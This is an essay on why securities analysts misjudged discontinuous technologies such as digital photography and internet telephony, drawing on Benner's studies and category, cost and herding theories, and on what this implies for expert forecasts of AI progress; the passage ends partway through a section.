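# How expert evaluators misread discontinuous technologies, and what that implies for AI forecasts

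## Analysts, discontinuous technologies and AI forecasters

Securities analysts forecast the earnings of publicly traded companies and advise investors to buy, hold or sell their shares. Management researchers have reread old analyst reports to see how well analysts judged companies when a new technology was replacing the one those companies depended on. The best-known case is Eastman Kodak, the American film maker. Between 1990 and 1996, analysts at five brokerages never mentioned Kodak's new digital camera, the DCS 100, while the press ran 493 items on the company's digital products, according to INFORMS's *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), a press release on a study by Mary Benner of the Wharton School. The comparison is uneven because it sets one camera against a whole product range. But the study itself, Benner's *Securities Analysts and Incumbent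 Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010), also found that for several years analysts largely ignored what established companies were doing with the new technology.

The analysts must have known about electronic cameras. In July 1991, CNN Money (1991) described Kodak and Polaroid as running a desperate race against electronics manufacturers. The same article cited securities analysts who said the Mavica, an electronic still camera that Sony had launched in 1984, was gathering dust in the shops. They seem to have been right about the Mavica.

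If specialists could miss the digital camera, the economists, researchers and official bodies who expect moderate change from artificial intelligence may be missing something too. Whether that follows depends on what the analysts' job was, what kind of change they faced, and what sort of mistake they made.

### What a securities analyst produces

An analyst's report usually contains an earnings forecast (the profit the company will make in coming quarters and years), a price target (the share price the analyst expects) and a recommendation. Benner and Ranganathan (2011), in *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, use a five-point scale for recommendations, from 1 for "strong buy" to 5 for "sell". A company's consensus rating is the average recommendation of all the analysts who follow it. Most of the research concerns "sell-side" analysts, who work for brokerages and investment banks and supply their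 reports to investors.

These analysts specialise. In an LSE post about their 2017 paper *Before an Analyst Becomes an Analyst*, Bradley, Gokkaya and Liu write that a typical analyst follows 10 to 15 companies in one or a few industries. Clients value this specialisation. For over a decade, investing institutions ranked industry knowledge as the most important trait in an analyst every year. They have some reason to value it. In a sample of more than 100,000 forecast revisions from 1983 to 2011, analysts who had once worked in the industry they covered forecast its earnings 3.6% more accurately than others. Their recommendations also did about 4% better per year than those of analysts without that background. But the sample pools all kinds of industries and years, so it can't show whether the advantage holds when an industry's technology is being replaced.

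Companies care about analyst coverage because it affects their share price. When a company loses an analyst, investors have less information, trading declines and the share price falls. These effects are worse if the analyst knew the industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has told investors that analysts' recommendations can move prices significantly, especially when made on television (SEC 2011). It has also warned that analysts sometimes own shares in the companies they cover (SEC, *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*).

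Benner and Ranganathan tested whether this pressure affects managers' decisions. They compared companies in photography, fixed-line telephony and newspapers, all threatened by digital substitutes between 2000 and 2007, with food companies, which faced no such threat. When analysts' ratings of a threatened company worsened, its capital spending tended to fall the following year, and the link was stronger than in the rest of the sample. Companies that kept investing despite bad ratings were more likely to announce share buybacks, which usually please shareholders. The study compares each company with itself over time and controls for revenue, earnings, debt and share price. It still can't fully rule out that analysts downgraded companies whose prospects were fading and that would have cut spending anyway. Some managers certainly felt the pressure. Verizon's chief executive, Ivan Seidenberg,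 answered that "our Company cannot be afraid of you" when an analyst asked about the telephone company's rising investment in 2004.

### What counts as a discontinuity

People use "discontinuous" and "disruptive" loosely, and a lesson from Kodak that holds in one sense of the words can fail in another.

In management research, a discontinuous technology is one that replaces the basis of an existing product instead of improving it, as digital sensors replaced film. The standard definition, from Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson in 1986, is an advance so great that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". They distinguished advances that make existing companies' skills worthless from advances that build on those skills. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) gives the electronic calculator as an example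 of the first kind. It devalued electromechanical calculator makers' engineering knowledge. It also devalued their service networks, because the new machines did not need servicing and ordinary office-equipment retailers could sell them.

Companies established in the old technology, or incumbents, don't always lose from such a change. EMI invented the CAT scanner and then lost the market to GE, which already had a reputation among hospitals for quality and service. Rothaermel and Hill studied four industries over 26 years and found broad support for the idea that incumbents as a group do worse when newcomers can buy whatever else they need to bring the product to market, and better when selling it takes something scarce that incumbents already own, such as GE's reputation with hospitals. So an analyst who stays keen on an incumbent through a technological upheaval may have noticed the upheaval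 and may be right about the shares.

Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen's term "disruption" is narrower. In his theory, as World Economic Forum (2016) summarises it, a smaller company with fewer resources starts with customers whom the incumbent neglects because others are more profitable, or with people who weren't buying at all. Steel minimills are a standard example. They began with reinforcing bar, the cheapest and least profitable steel, which the big mills were content to give up, and then moved into better grades. Uber is not disruptive in this sense, according to a Harvard Business Review article by Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald that Fortune (2015) reported on. They wrote it partly because they worried that loose use of the term would ruin the theory. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, sets out the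 theory's claims, which can be checked case by case: incumbents keep improving their products, they overshoot what customers need, they are able to respond to the newcomer, and they flounder anyway.

AI forecasters often use "discontinuous" in yet another sense, to describe a sudden jump in a measured trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures these jumps in years. It uses trend extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate of change will continue, and counts how many years ahead of that trend the new value is. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic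 telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose 2012 competition win helped to start the boom in neural networks, was a jump of less than ten years relative to the contest results of the previous two years. The ratings of the best chess programs also showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

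Whether a technology counts as discontinuous depends on what is measured and which trend is fitted to the earlier data. Nuclear weapons did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. The tonnage of Royal Navy battleships made eleven jumps of more than ten years' expected progress relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic one. AI Impacts found at least one jump of that size in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

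A technology can be discontinuous in one of these senses and not in another. Digital photography replaced film without any obvious jump, and seventeen years passed between the Mavica and Polaroid's bankruptcy in 2001. The Burj Khalifa put the height of free-standing structures about 30 years ahead of trend but made no other building obsolete. AI capabilities could likewise improve smoothly and still make existing products obsolete.

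### Misreadings, errors and biases

Evaluators can misread a technology simply by overlooking it. Benner's *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (2008) suggests that this happened with digital imaging and internet telephony, which analysts covering photography and telephone companies mostly left out of their reports.

An evaluator can also notice the technology but judge it by the wrong measure. In 2003, a year after the internet-telephone company Vonage launched, a Deutsche Bank report on Verizon gave free cash flow (the cash left over after investment) as the main reason to own the shares. Spending to meet the new competition lowers free cash flow in the year the money goes out, whatever it brings in later. Researchers use the term "evaluative schema" for the measures and assumptions by which an analyst decides what makes a company valuable. A related idea,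 category anchoring, is judging a new thing by the standards of the class one first puts it in and then adjusting too little. However, showing that a measure was old doesn't prove it was wrong. If the new spending would never have earned a return, handing the cash to shareholders was good advice.

An evaluator can also see the technology, measure it sensibly, and still misjudge its speed or size in either direction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey on AI in 2025 and finds that participants were about right on test scores but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care.

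Misses in both directions are a reason to distinguish error from bias. An error is the gap between a forecast and what happened. A bias is an error that repeats in one direction, so the average error stays away from zero however many forecasts one collects. Suppose one forecaster dates four inventions and misses by −2, −3, −1 and −2 years, while another misses by −3, +3, −2 and +2. The first has an average error of −2 and the second an average of zero, but the first is more accurate. The average squared error, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, is 4.5 for the first and 6.5 for the second. If the first forecaster's bias is stable, adding two years to each forecast will correct it. The second forecaster's errors already average zero, so adding a fixed number of years to each forecast would not make them more accurate.

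Showing a bias requires many reasonably independent forecasts. If twenty analysts all misjudge Kodak in the same year, that is closer to one error than to twenty. Selection on the outcome, or choosing cases because the technology succeeded, also skews the evidence, because it makes anyone who doubted the technology look foolish. Doubters would look shrewd in a collection of flops that included the Mavica.

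### Who forecasts AI, and in what units

AI forecasts come from several groups. Some forecasters are AI researchers who answer surveys, as in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Others are superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Economists and official bodies forecast growth, productivity and employment. The OECD estimates AI's contribution to labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade in the countries most exposed to it. Financial analysts forecast the earnings of companies that build or buy AI. The heads of AI companies also make predictions, and they see systems before the public does but have a product to sell. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compare with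 much more moderate estimates in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

A survey's results also depend on who responds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, described the participants in the survey on 2025, with some deliberate oversimplification, as junior AI professionals who expect machines to match people by 2040 and fear terrible consequences. Other groups may forecast more or less accurately than they did.

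Many of the questions concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to score AI systems. RE-Bench, for example, consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. Benchmarks make forecasts easy to check, since by a set date a system either has or hasn't beaten the predicted score. They are less useful for judging what a score means for anyone's work.

The time horizon is an attempt at a more meaningful unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research group METR, explains the procedure. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time.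 The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

The time horizon is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone; on tasks it can do, the system is usually several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and tidier than most paid work. In METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that people overstate its precision.

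Experts underestimated the speed of AI progress in a 2026 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May, expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the level the median expert had expected after eight months.

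The median in such reports is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If three people name 2030, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2040 and the mean is about 2053. If the last person changes 2090 to 2190, the mean moves by 33 years and the median does not change. Each person's answer is often itself a median, because people give a range of possibilities and the organisers take the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* instead averaged the respondents' whole probability curves. The average curve gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance by 2027, so the group thought such an early arrival unlikely but had not ruled it out.

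### Valuing a company and predicting a capability

Analysts value companies, while most AI forecasters predict what machines will be able to do. How a new capability affects a company's value depends on whether customers want it, how fast they adopt it, what they pay, and which companies keep the money. An analyst in 1995 could have been certain that digital cameras would replace film and still have had little reason to discuss them in a report on Kodak's profits for 1996. Likewise, a forecaster could predict a benchmark score exactly without knowing which companies' shares to buy.

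Karger and colleagues separate these steps in their survey, asking first how capable AI will be by 2030 and then what would happen to the economy at each level of capability. Experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from the second step. AI forecasters' work sometimes overlaps with that of analysts. One round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, dealt with how AI-driven research might affect the leading AI companies.

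To apply the lesson of Kodak to AI forecasters, one has to identify the cause of the analysts' mistake and show that it affects the forecasters too. Specialisation is an obvious candidate, but it is hard to apply to AI forecasters. An analyst assigned to photography may have had little professional reason to follow Sony, whereas a researcher answering a question about every task that humans do has no assigned industry.

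## Theories of why competent evaluators misjudge new technologies

An analyst values a company largely by comparing it with similar companies, and someone has to decide which companies are similar. *Categorizing Categorization Research* (Vergne and Wry, 2013) reviews 97 papers on how people sort films into genres, mutual funds into high and low risk, and companies into industries. Categories save effort, and they also "provide an anchor for making judgments about value and worth". Researchers in this field assume that evaluators have limited attention and sometimes make mistakes, which is true of competent people too.

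### Companies that fit no category

In 1999 the sociologist Ezra Zuckerman used this idea, which researchers call the categorical imperative, to build a theory of share prices. Investors can't study every company, so they choose a category and compare the companies within it on their merits, with help from analysts who specialise by industry. These analysts may not cover a company that straddles two industries. Fewer investors then consider it, and its shares sell for less than they otherwise would. Zuckerman called this shortfall the illegitimacy discount.

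Analysts can also keep covering a company but compare it with the wrong firms. According to *The Influence of Analysts on Innovation* (Benner and Beunza, 2023), analysts continued to treat Pepsi as a drinks company after it bought Taco Bell, Pizza Hut and KFC.

The theory depends on the misfit company being as good as the others. If operating in several industries makes a company worse at each of them, its low price reflects that weakness, not its failure to fit a category. The theory would also be weakened if companies that the specialists ignore sold for as much as equally profitable companies that they cover. The evidence on whether they do is shaky, since *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) Categorical Imperative* did not reproduce two of the three sets of results in the original test.

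In *The Categorical Imperative Revisited*, Zuckerman (2017) puts more emphasis than in his earlier work on categories as generally useful tools for sorting and screening. On this view, the pressure to conform to them depends on what the audience wants and how it thinks value arises. A fund looking for the next great growth company should be less deterred by an unusual business than a fund that wants steady dividends.

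Benner (2007), in *The incumbent discount*, extended the argument to established companies facing a radical new technology. Such a company already has a category, analysts who follow it, and shareholders who bought it for what companies in that category usually deliver. The technology forces it to invest outside that category, and the further it moves, the more its share price falls. Managers who see the fall may cut back on the investment, and outsiders might then blame the company's rigidity even though some of the pressure came from the market.

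If analysts judge a new business itself, they should react alike to companies that enter it from different industries. Benner and Ranganathan's *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies* studied cable and telephone companies as they moved into each other's markets. Analysts reacted differently to the two groups and tended to leave each company in its old category. That fits the theory that analysts judge companies by category, but cable and telephone companies also started with different networks and costs, so analysts might have rated them differently even if they ignored categories.

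### The cost of working out what a company is worth

Litov, Moreton and Zenger give a more economic explanation for a similar discount in *Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox* (2012). An unusual combination of businesses takes an analyst longer to understand than a standard one, but the bank that employs the analyst earns no more for the extra hours. The bank therefore reduces its coverage or drops it, and the share price suffers, as it tends to when any company loses an analyst. The paradox is that the unusualness that lowers the share price is also what a company needs to earn more than its competitors, because they will soon copy anything ordinary.

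The best example in *The Lemons Problem in Markets for Strategy* (Benner and Zenger, 2016) is Monsanto. The paper reprints at length a 1999 report in which analysts at the brokerage PaineWebber called for the company's break-up. Analysing Monsanto properly took expertise in pharmaceuticals, agricultural chemicals and agricultural biotechnology, which Wall Street analysed separately. PaineWebber had put its specialists together and found that "just coordinating a simple thing like work schedules requires lots of effort". It did not expect other brokerages to bother, and concluded that Monsanto would probably have to change its structure to be more properly analysed and valued. The analysts also thought the combination wasn't working as a business.

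The cost argument and the category argument are hard to tell apart in practice, because a company that fits no category is usually also expensive to analyse. One test is to see what happens when analysis gets cheaper but the categories don't change, for instance because companies publish more detail or analysts get better tools. If the discount on unusual strategies shrinks, that would favour the cost argument. If it stays the same, the category argument would look like the better explanation.

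A second problem is that investors can't rely on what the managers tell them. Benner and Zenger's argument for this borrows from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Buyers can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of sound cars find the offer too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars drop out as well. Without a remedy such as a warranty or an independent inspection, only lemons are left.

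In Benner and Zenger's version, managers are selling a strategy to investors. The managers may know that it is good, but managers with bad strategies praise theirs just as warmly, some of them sincerely. Investors who can't tell the difference mark down both. Benner and Zenger argue that the problem is worst for the best strategies, because whatever makes a strategy hard for rivals to understand and copy also makes it hard for investors to understand.

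Unlike the owner of a used car, a manager can change what is on offer by picking a more familiar strategy that investors will value correctly, even if it is worth less in the long run. Benner and Zenger therefore expect a market "rife with compromise in selected strategies" rather than one full of lemons. Some companies may instead leave the stock market for private owners, who can study them closely. Similarly, Zenger said in Washington University in St. Louis' *How complex, unique business strategies are undervalued* that diversified corporations have turned into private equity firms, which don't need market analysts, rather than disappearing.

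The argument holds only if managers know more about their strategy's prospects than investors do. They know more about the details, but Benner and Zenger allow that managers may be overconfident, and a discount on an overconfident manager's plans brings the share price closer to the company's true value. The argument can be checked against later results, because if investors undervalue unusual strategies, the companies that pursue them should earn more than their share prices implied.

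### Careers, consensus and cash

An analyst may understand a new technology but have career reasons not to say what they think of it. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that people whose employers judge them against their peers have a reason to copy those peers, even when their own information suggests the peers are wrong, because a shared mistake looks more like bad luck than incompetence. Beunza and Garud (2005), in *Securities Analysts as Frame-Makers*, cite supporting evidence from Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon that analysts who made relatively bold forecasts were more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to win promotion.

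Evaluators can also imitate one another without fearing for their jobs. Suppose three analysts in turn decline to cover an unfamiliar company. A fourth has private reasons to like it, but takes the three refusals as evidence that the others know something, and declines as well. The fifth now sees four refusals. Economists call this an informational cascade, and the resulting consensus may rest on the opinions of the first one or two people.

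Both kinds of imitation should be stronger when a company is hard to analyse. *Corporate strategy uniqueness, analyst herding, and financing constraints* (2020) reports more herding among analysts of companies with unusual strategies. Analysts also have a career incentive to stay with the kinds of companies they know. *Does Industry Competition Influence Analyst Coverage Decisions and Career Outcomes* reports that analysts tend to take on companies that compete with those they already follow, and that analysts who cover competitors are more likely to become star analysts.

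Career risk and herding don't explain why analysts would be too sceptical in particular, since a herd can also be too enthusiastic. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) gave profit and sociology as reasons for analysts' persistent reluctance to report bad news. Beunza and Garud note that top-ranked internet analysts resisted downgrading shares even as prices collapsed in 2000 and 2001. Career risk better explains why analysts are slow to change their minds than why they hold their initial views.

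The demand for near-term cash works against new technologies, which cost money before they earn any. Benner and Beunza describe how this demand develops. Once a company makes steady profits, analysts can value it with standard formulas based on earnings or cash flow. The company then attracts shareholders who want a predictable income, analysts write for those shareholders, and managers learn to report results in the same terms.

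An analyst who looks only at near-term cash flow leaves out what a new product could earn later. In a hypothetical example, a company's old business earns $100 million a year, and will continue to do so whether or not the company develops a new product. The new product would cost $50 million a year for two years. If it succeeds, it will bring in $120 million a year for the next ten years, and if it fails it will bring in nothing. Over the first two years the company would net $200 million without the project and $100 million with it, so an analyst who looks only at those years will advise against it.

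Finding the long-run value means discounting future money at 10% a year, so that $110 a year from now is worth $100 today. If all payments fall at the end of the year, the spending costs $87 million in today's money and a success would be worth $609 million. The expected value is $609 million times the chance of success, minus $87 million.

| Chance of success | Effect on cash over two years | Expected long-run value |
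|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$100 million | −$26 million |
| 15% | −$100 million | +$5 million |
| 20% | −$100 million | +$35 million |

The two-year cash flow in the middle column is the same whatever a project's chance of success, so an analyst who relies on it would advise against even a project that was certain to succeed. That advice is right for projects with less than about a 14% chance of success and wrong for all the better ones. Experience won't necessarily correct the mistake, because a project with a 20% chance is worth doing but fails four times out of five, and each time it fails, the analyst who advised against it seems to have been right.

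If incentives are the cause, analysts with less to lose should speak more freely. As some support for this, Beunza and Garud cite evidence that analysts of middling status, whose standing is insecure, are especially inclined to conform to what the people around them expect. But those people include executives of the companies they cover, so the analysts' reports are too optimistic.

### Analysts who build new frames

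Beunza and Garud think this account makes analysts sound too passive. If analysts only enforced existing categories, it would be hard to explain how "Internet and New Media" became a category in the late 1990s, or why companies in it sold at a premium. Beunza and Garud compared the reports on Amazon by Henry Blodget, then an analyst at CIBC Oppenheimer, with those of his critics.

On 16 December 1998 Blodget raised his price target for Amazon from $150 to $400. Hours later Jonathan Cohen of Merrill Lynch valued the shares at $50 and advised investors to sell. Both analysts knew about Amazon's strong Thanksgiving sales, and both showed their calculations. Blodget's target was roughly the average of three estimates: $300, $380 and $500. Their revenue forecasts had already diverged earlier that autumn, when Blodget forecast $2.5 billion for 2000 and Cohen $0.8 billion. Their expectations for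 Amazon's eventual operating margin were closer, at 12% for Blodget and 10% for Cohen.

Nobody could look these numbers up, so each analyst estimated them by comparison with another company. Blodget saw an internet company that could sell almost anything, modeled its profits on those of the computer maker Dell, and focused on revenue growth. Cohen saw a bookseller, compared it with Barnes & Noble, and focused on its losses. Beunza and Garud call this combination of category, analogy and measure a calculative frame. They attribute the gap between the $400 and $50 price targets to the revenue and margin estimates, but those estimates explain only part of it. The estimates imply profits of $300 million and $80 million, a ratio of less than four to one, while the price targets differed by eight to one, so the analysts must also have disagreed about how much a dollar of profit was worth.

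The following spring Amazon announced that it expected larger losses than before. A columnist at Barron's, the financial weekly, took this as proof that the shares were overpriced. Blodget replied that Amazon was investing the money, not losing it, and would be worth less in a few years if it cut back to show a profit. Beunza and Garud see this disagreement as a challenge to Bayesian updating, the usual model of rational belief, in which people revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. They say that two rational people who receive the same news should at least revise their beliefs in the same direction. That is stricter than Bayes' rule, which lets people move apart if they disagree about what the news indicates. A loss is encouraging if heavy spending is typical of future giants and discouraging if it is typical of failing shops, and an analyst's frame helps settle which of these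 he assumes before the news arrives.

Amazon's shares passed $400 within three weeks of Blodget's call, and *Institutional Investor* magazine's readers ranked him the top internet analyst in 2000. Beunza and Garud write that mounting losses had "settled the case" against the optimists by the end of that year, a verdict that looks odd now. Blodget's career doesn't fit the herding theory well, since he took a bold position and became a star. But Beunza and Garud chose him because he was a star, so his case can't show how bold calls usually affect analysts' careers. He also left the profession after investigators found emails in which he privately criticised companies he was recommending. Beunza and Garud point out that those emails were about companies other than Amazon and came later than his Amazon call.

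Benner and Beunza examine when analysts help or hinder a new technology. They expect analysts to look for a new frame when a newly listed company does something new to the world, presents itself as unlike existing companies, and has a high share price but little profit to justify it. Tesla met all three conditions. One analyst drove a Tesla for seven months before upgrading the shares, and others decided it made no sense to value the company like a conventional carmaker. A new frame makes such a company easier to understand, so it can raise money more cheaply and keep operating.

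Analysts then settle on whichever frame best predicts the share price. As the company becomes profitable, standard valuation formulas start to work, and the company learns to deliver what analysts using that frame reward. From then on, the frame constrains the company. When Amazon moved into cloud computing in 2006, its shares fell by 20% and many analysts recommended selling, because they had come to think of it as an internet retailer. Amazon persisted, and by 2022 Jeff Bezos could point to $62 billion in revenue from that business. Benner and Beunza think most companies would have found the pressure hard to resist. They expect analysts to adopt a new frame for an established company only rarely, perhaps after its new business has brought in revenue that the old measures can't explain.

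This theory explains the different treatment of Tesla and Kodak, but it weakens the idea that analysts speed up a technology's acceptance. The high share price comes before the new frame, so investors were already keen, and Benner and Beunza accept that analysts at this stage mostly organise and pass on what investors and managers already believe. A new frame can also be a bad one, as the losses of investors who bought dot-com shares in early 2000 show. The theory would fail if analysts regularly devised new frames for established companies before the new business had earned anything.

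### When a discount is correct

Investors may also mark down uncertain projects because most of them fail. Benner told the Star Tribune that a company's share price tends to drop when it announces an acquisition, because investors have grown used to acquisitions that don't pay off. Some of those acquisitions turn out well, but marking them down was still reasonable.

Suppose that many companies propose the invented project from the table. Half of the projects have a 20% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, but investors can't tell which are which. The average chance is 15%, so they value every project at $5 million. They undervalue each of the better projects by about $30 million and overvalue each of the others by about the same amount. Their valuations are right on average, and they could improve them only with better information. A historian who later studied only the successes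 would find that investors had undervalued two-thirds of them, and might conclude that investors were prejudiced against new technology.

A discount can do damage even when investors have set it correctly. If the managers of the good projects give up because investors discount their projects so heavily, only projects with a 10% chance of success remain, and each of those loses $26 million on average. This is the lemons problem that Benner and Zenger describe.

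Thin analyst coverage may also be informative. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) assumes that analysts with limited time prefer to cover companies with better prospects. If so, analysts may neglect a company because they expect it to do badly, and its low price may reflect the same poor prospects. Being unusual can also be a handicap. *The technological uniqueness paradox* (2026), published in *Strategic Management Journal*, describes how a company whose patents differ from its competitors' learns less from their discoveries, though competitors also find the company harder to copy.

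If discounts are correct on average, companies with discounted shares should do no better afterwards than other companies of similar risk. If they consistently do better, investors discounted them too heavily. This test works for acquisitions because there are many past cases to examine. With a new technology, investors must first choose which past cases are comparable. Blodget and Cohen could both have cited the past performance of companies like Amazon, but they would have chosen different companies.

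## What analysts wrote about film and telephone companies

Old analyst reports are useful evidence because analysts wrote them before anyone knew which technology would win. Mary Benner collected reports on established companies in photography, where digital cameras replaced film, and in fixed-line telephony, where people began to make calls over the internet. She looked at which of the companies' plans analysts noticed, which they liked, and what reasons they gave for raising a rating.

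### Kodak and Polaroid

Benner read 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid, totaling 8,166 pages. According to INFORMS, they came from five brokerages (Morgan Stanley, Prudential, Smith Barney, Paine Webber and Credit Suisse First Boston) and dated from 1990 to 2001, the year Polaroid went bankrupt. If every brokerage followed both companies throughout, each wrote about seven reports a year per company, so the analysts had many chances to discuss digital cameras.

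Benner sorted the products discussed in the reports into those that extended film, those that responded directly to digital technology, and hybrids of the two. She then compared how much attention analysts paid to each kind and whether they were positive or critical. Kodak's two prominent hybrids were Photo CD, which put film photographs onto a compact disc, and APS, a film format that stored data alongside the pictures. Between 1990 and 1996, the analysts mentioned Photo CD 38 times and APS 144 times, but never mentioned the DCS 100.

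Analysts could get interested in a new product before it had earned anything, at least when it gave people another reason to buy film. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that financial analysts had received Photo CD well, a year before Kodak planned to start selling it. So a lack of earnings may not be enough to explain why analysts don't discuss a new product.

The zero for the DCS 100 is weaker evidence against the analysts than it looks. It was an expensive camera for press photographers, and even an analyst who took digital photography seriously might have left it out of a report on Kodak's earnings. Some analysts knew that Kodak was spending money on digital products, because they complained about it. Benner and Beunza quote a 1994 report in which Prudential's analysts looked forward to shareholders finding out how much of their money Kodak had wasted on "digital nonsense". INFORMS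 also describes the analysts as consistently critical of the digital cameras, which they couldn't have been if they had ignored them all.

The count of 493 press items on Kodak's digital products is also a generous measure of press attention. It averages about 70 a year across all the publications in a large news database, and some of the items probably began as Kodak publicity. For example, the Los Angeles Times article *Digital Imaging Will Be Big in Kodak’s Picture, Sources Say* previewed a marketing event at which Kodak was about to announce a $1,000 digital camera. Journalists cover a launch because it is new, whereas analysts have to decide whether it changes the profit forecast.

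The rating upgrades are better evidence, since they don't depend on which camera one counts. When analysts raised Kodak to "buy" or "strong buy", they consistently cited the performance of film. This isn't surprising, since film was earning the money, but it shows that their enthusiasm rested on the technology that was about to disappear. They began to acknowledge how important digital photography had become only in 2001, the last year of the study.

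### Ratings and share prices that barely moved

Benner's earlier paper, *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities*, is subtitled "A non-event study in two industries", a play on the event study, a standard method in finance. Researchers estimate how a share would have moved with the rest of the market around the date of some news, and treat any further movement as the reaction to the news. Benner found that for several years neither digital photography nor internet telephony seemed to have much influence on recommendations or share prices. She concluded that analysts and investors kept rewarding companies for cash from the old business even as it became more certain that the old technology was finished.

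Whether investors were wrong depends on how long they expected the old business to last. Suppose a company's film profits stay level for ten years and then stop. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those profits are worth about 61% of what they would be worth if they continued forever. Investors who had expected them to continue forever should cut the value of the film business by about 39% when they learn the truth. If film has twenty years left, they should cut it by only 15%. If they learn this gradually, the fall will be spread over years of other news and hard to detect. So if the share price hardly moves, investors are making a serious mistake if the old technology has a few years left, but a small one if it has decades.

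The 2008 and 2010 papers also cover the same two industries, so the second adds detail to the first but doesn't independently confirm it.

### The telephone companies

Benner read 420 reports, or 3,298 pages, from Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank on Verizon, Qwest, SBC Communications and BellSouth, regional telephone companies that originated in the 1984 break-up of AT&T. The period ran from 2002, when Vonage began selling internet telephony, to 2005, when SBC merged with AT&T. The analysts did not comment on any of the companies' own internet products, such as Verizon's VoiceWing and Qwest's OneFlex, although the press published hundreds of articles about them. They mentioned the companies' applications for permission to sell long-distance calls nearly 800 times, almost twice per report. Those applications had a more obvious effect on the next year's revenue, but cheap internet calls threatened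 the long-distance business that the companies were applying to enter.

The analysts first mentioned internet telephony in April 2003, a year after Vonage entered the market, according to a passage from Benner's study in CBS News' *Wharton Study*. From 2004, Deutsche Bank's analyst put the same sentence in every report, listing "technology substitution" among the key risks to the shares. The analyst clearly knew about the threat by then, but investors can't learn from a standard warning how likely a risk is or how much profit it could destroy.

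Other banks paid more attention. Converge Digest's *Vonage* (2003) reported that Banc of America and Merrill Lynch warned investors in June 2003 that internet calls could reduce the regional companies' residential business. They considered cable companies the biggest threat. Neither bank was in Benner's telephone sample, and two banks are too few to show what Wall Street as a whole thought.

Even the two banks in the sample understood internet telephony perfectly well when cable companies were selling it. *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies* quotes their reports on both kinds of company, which were starting to sell the same package of telephone, television and internet service:

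| Date | Bank | Company | What the analysts wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | Morgan Stanley | Comcast (cable) | Internet telephony could reach its whole network within two years and win more customers than expected |
| July 2003 | Morgan Stanley | SBC (telephone) | Not yet convinced that consumers will want the package |
| June 2004 | Deutsche Bank | Cablevision (cable) | Clear success in introducing internet telephony |
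| September 2005 | Morgan Stanley | Verizon (telephone) | Excellent network, but costs are high and a pull-back would make the shares more attractive |
| October 2005 | Morgan Stanley | Comcast (cable) | Faster introduction will raise spending now but should produce stronger long-term growth |

On average, analysts rated the cable companies 0.34 points better than the telephone companies on the five-point scale. Cable shareholders tended to want growth, while telephone shareholders tended to want steady profits and dividends, so the same spending could look like progress to one group and waste to the other. But the spending may not have been the same. Verizon was running new fibre-optic cable to homes for its FiOS service. Benner and Ranganathan had each company's total capital spending but no breakdown of what it bought, so they couldn't compare the cost of gaining a customer on fibre with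 the cost on existing television cable.

The different reactions to VoiceWing and FiOS suggest that analysts mainly noticed new technologies that required heavy spending. Telephone companies could offer simple internet calls over their existing copper lines, and analysts said nothing about them. Fibre was expensive, and analysts wrote about it repeatedly, mostly to ask Verizon to stop building it. Prudential also complained about Kodak's spending. An analyst who values a company by its near-term cash flow will mainly notice what a new technology costs.

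### How the telephone analysts changed their measures

The analysts eventually changed their minds. In *Measuring Up?*, Benner and Ranganathan (2017) traced the change through analysts' reports and transcripts of earnings calls, where managers present results and take analysts' questions. They worked inductively from these texts, rather than testing a prediction made in advance, and found three stages.

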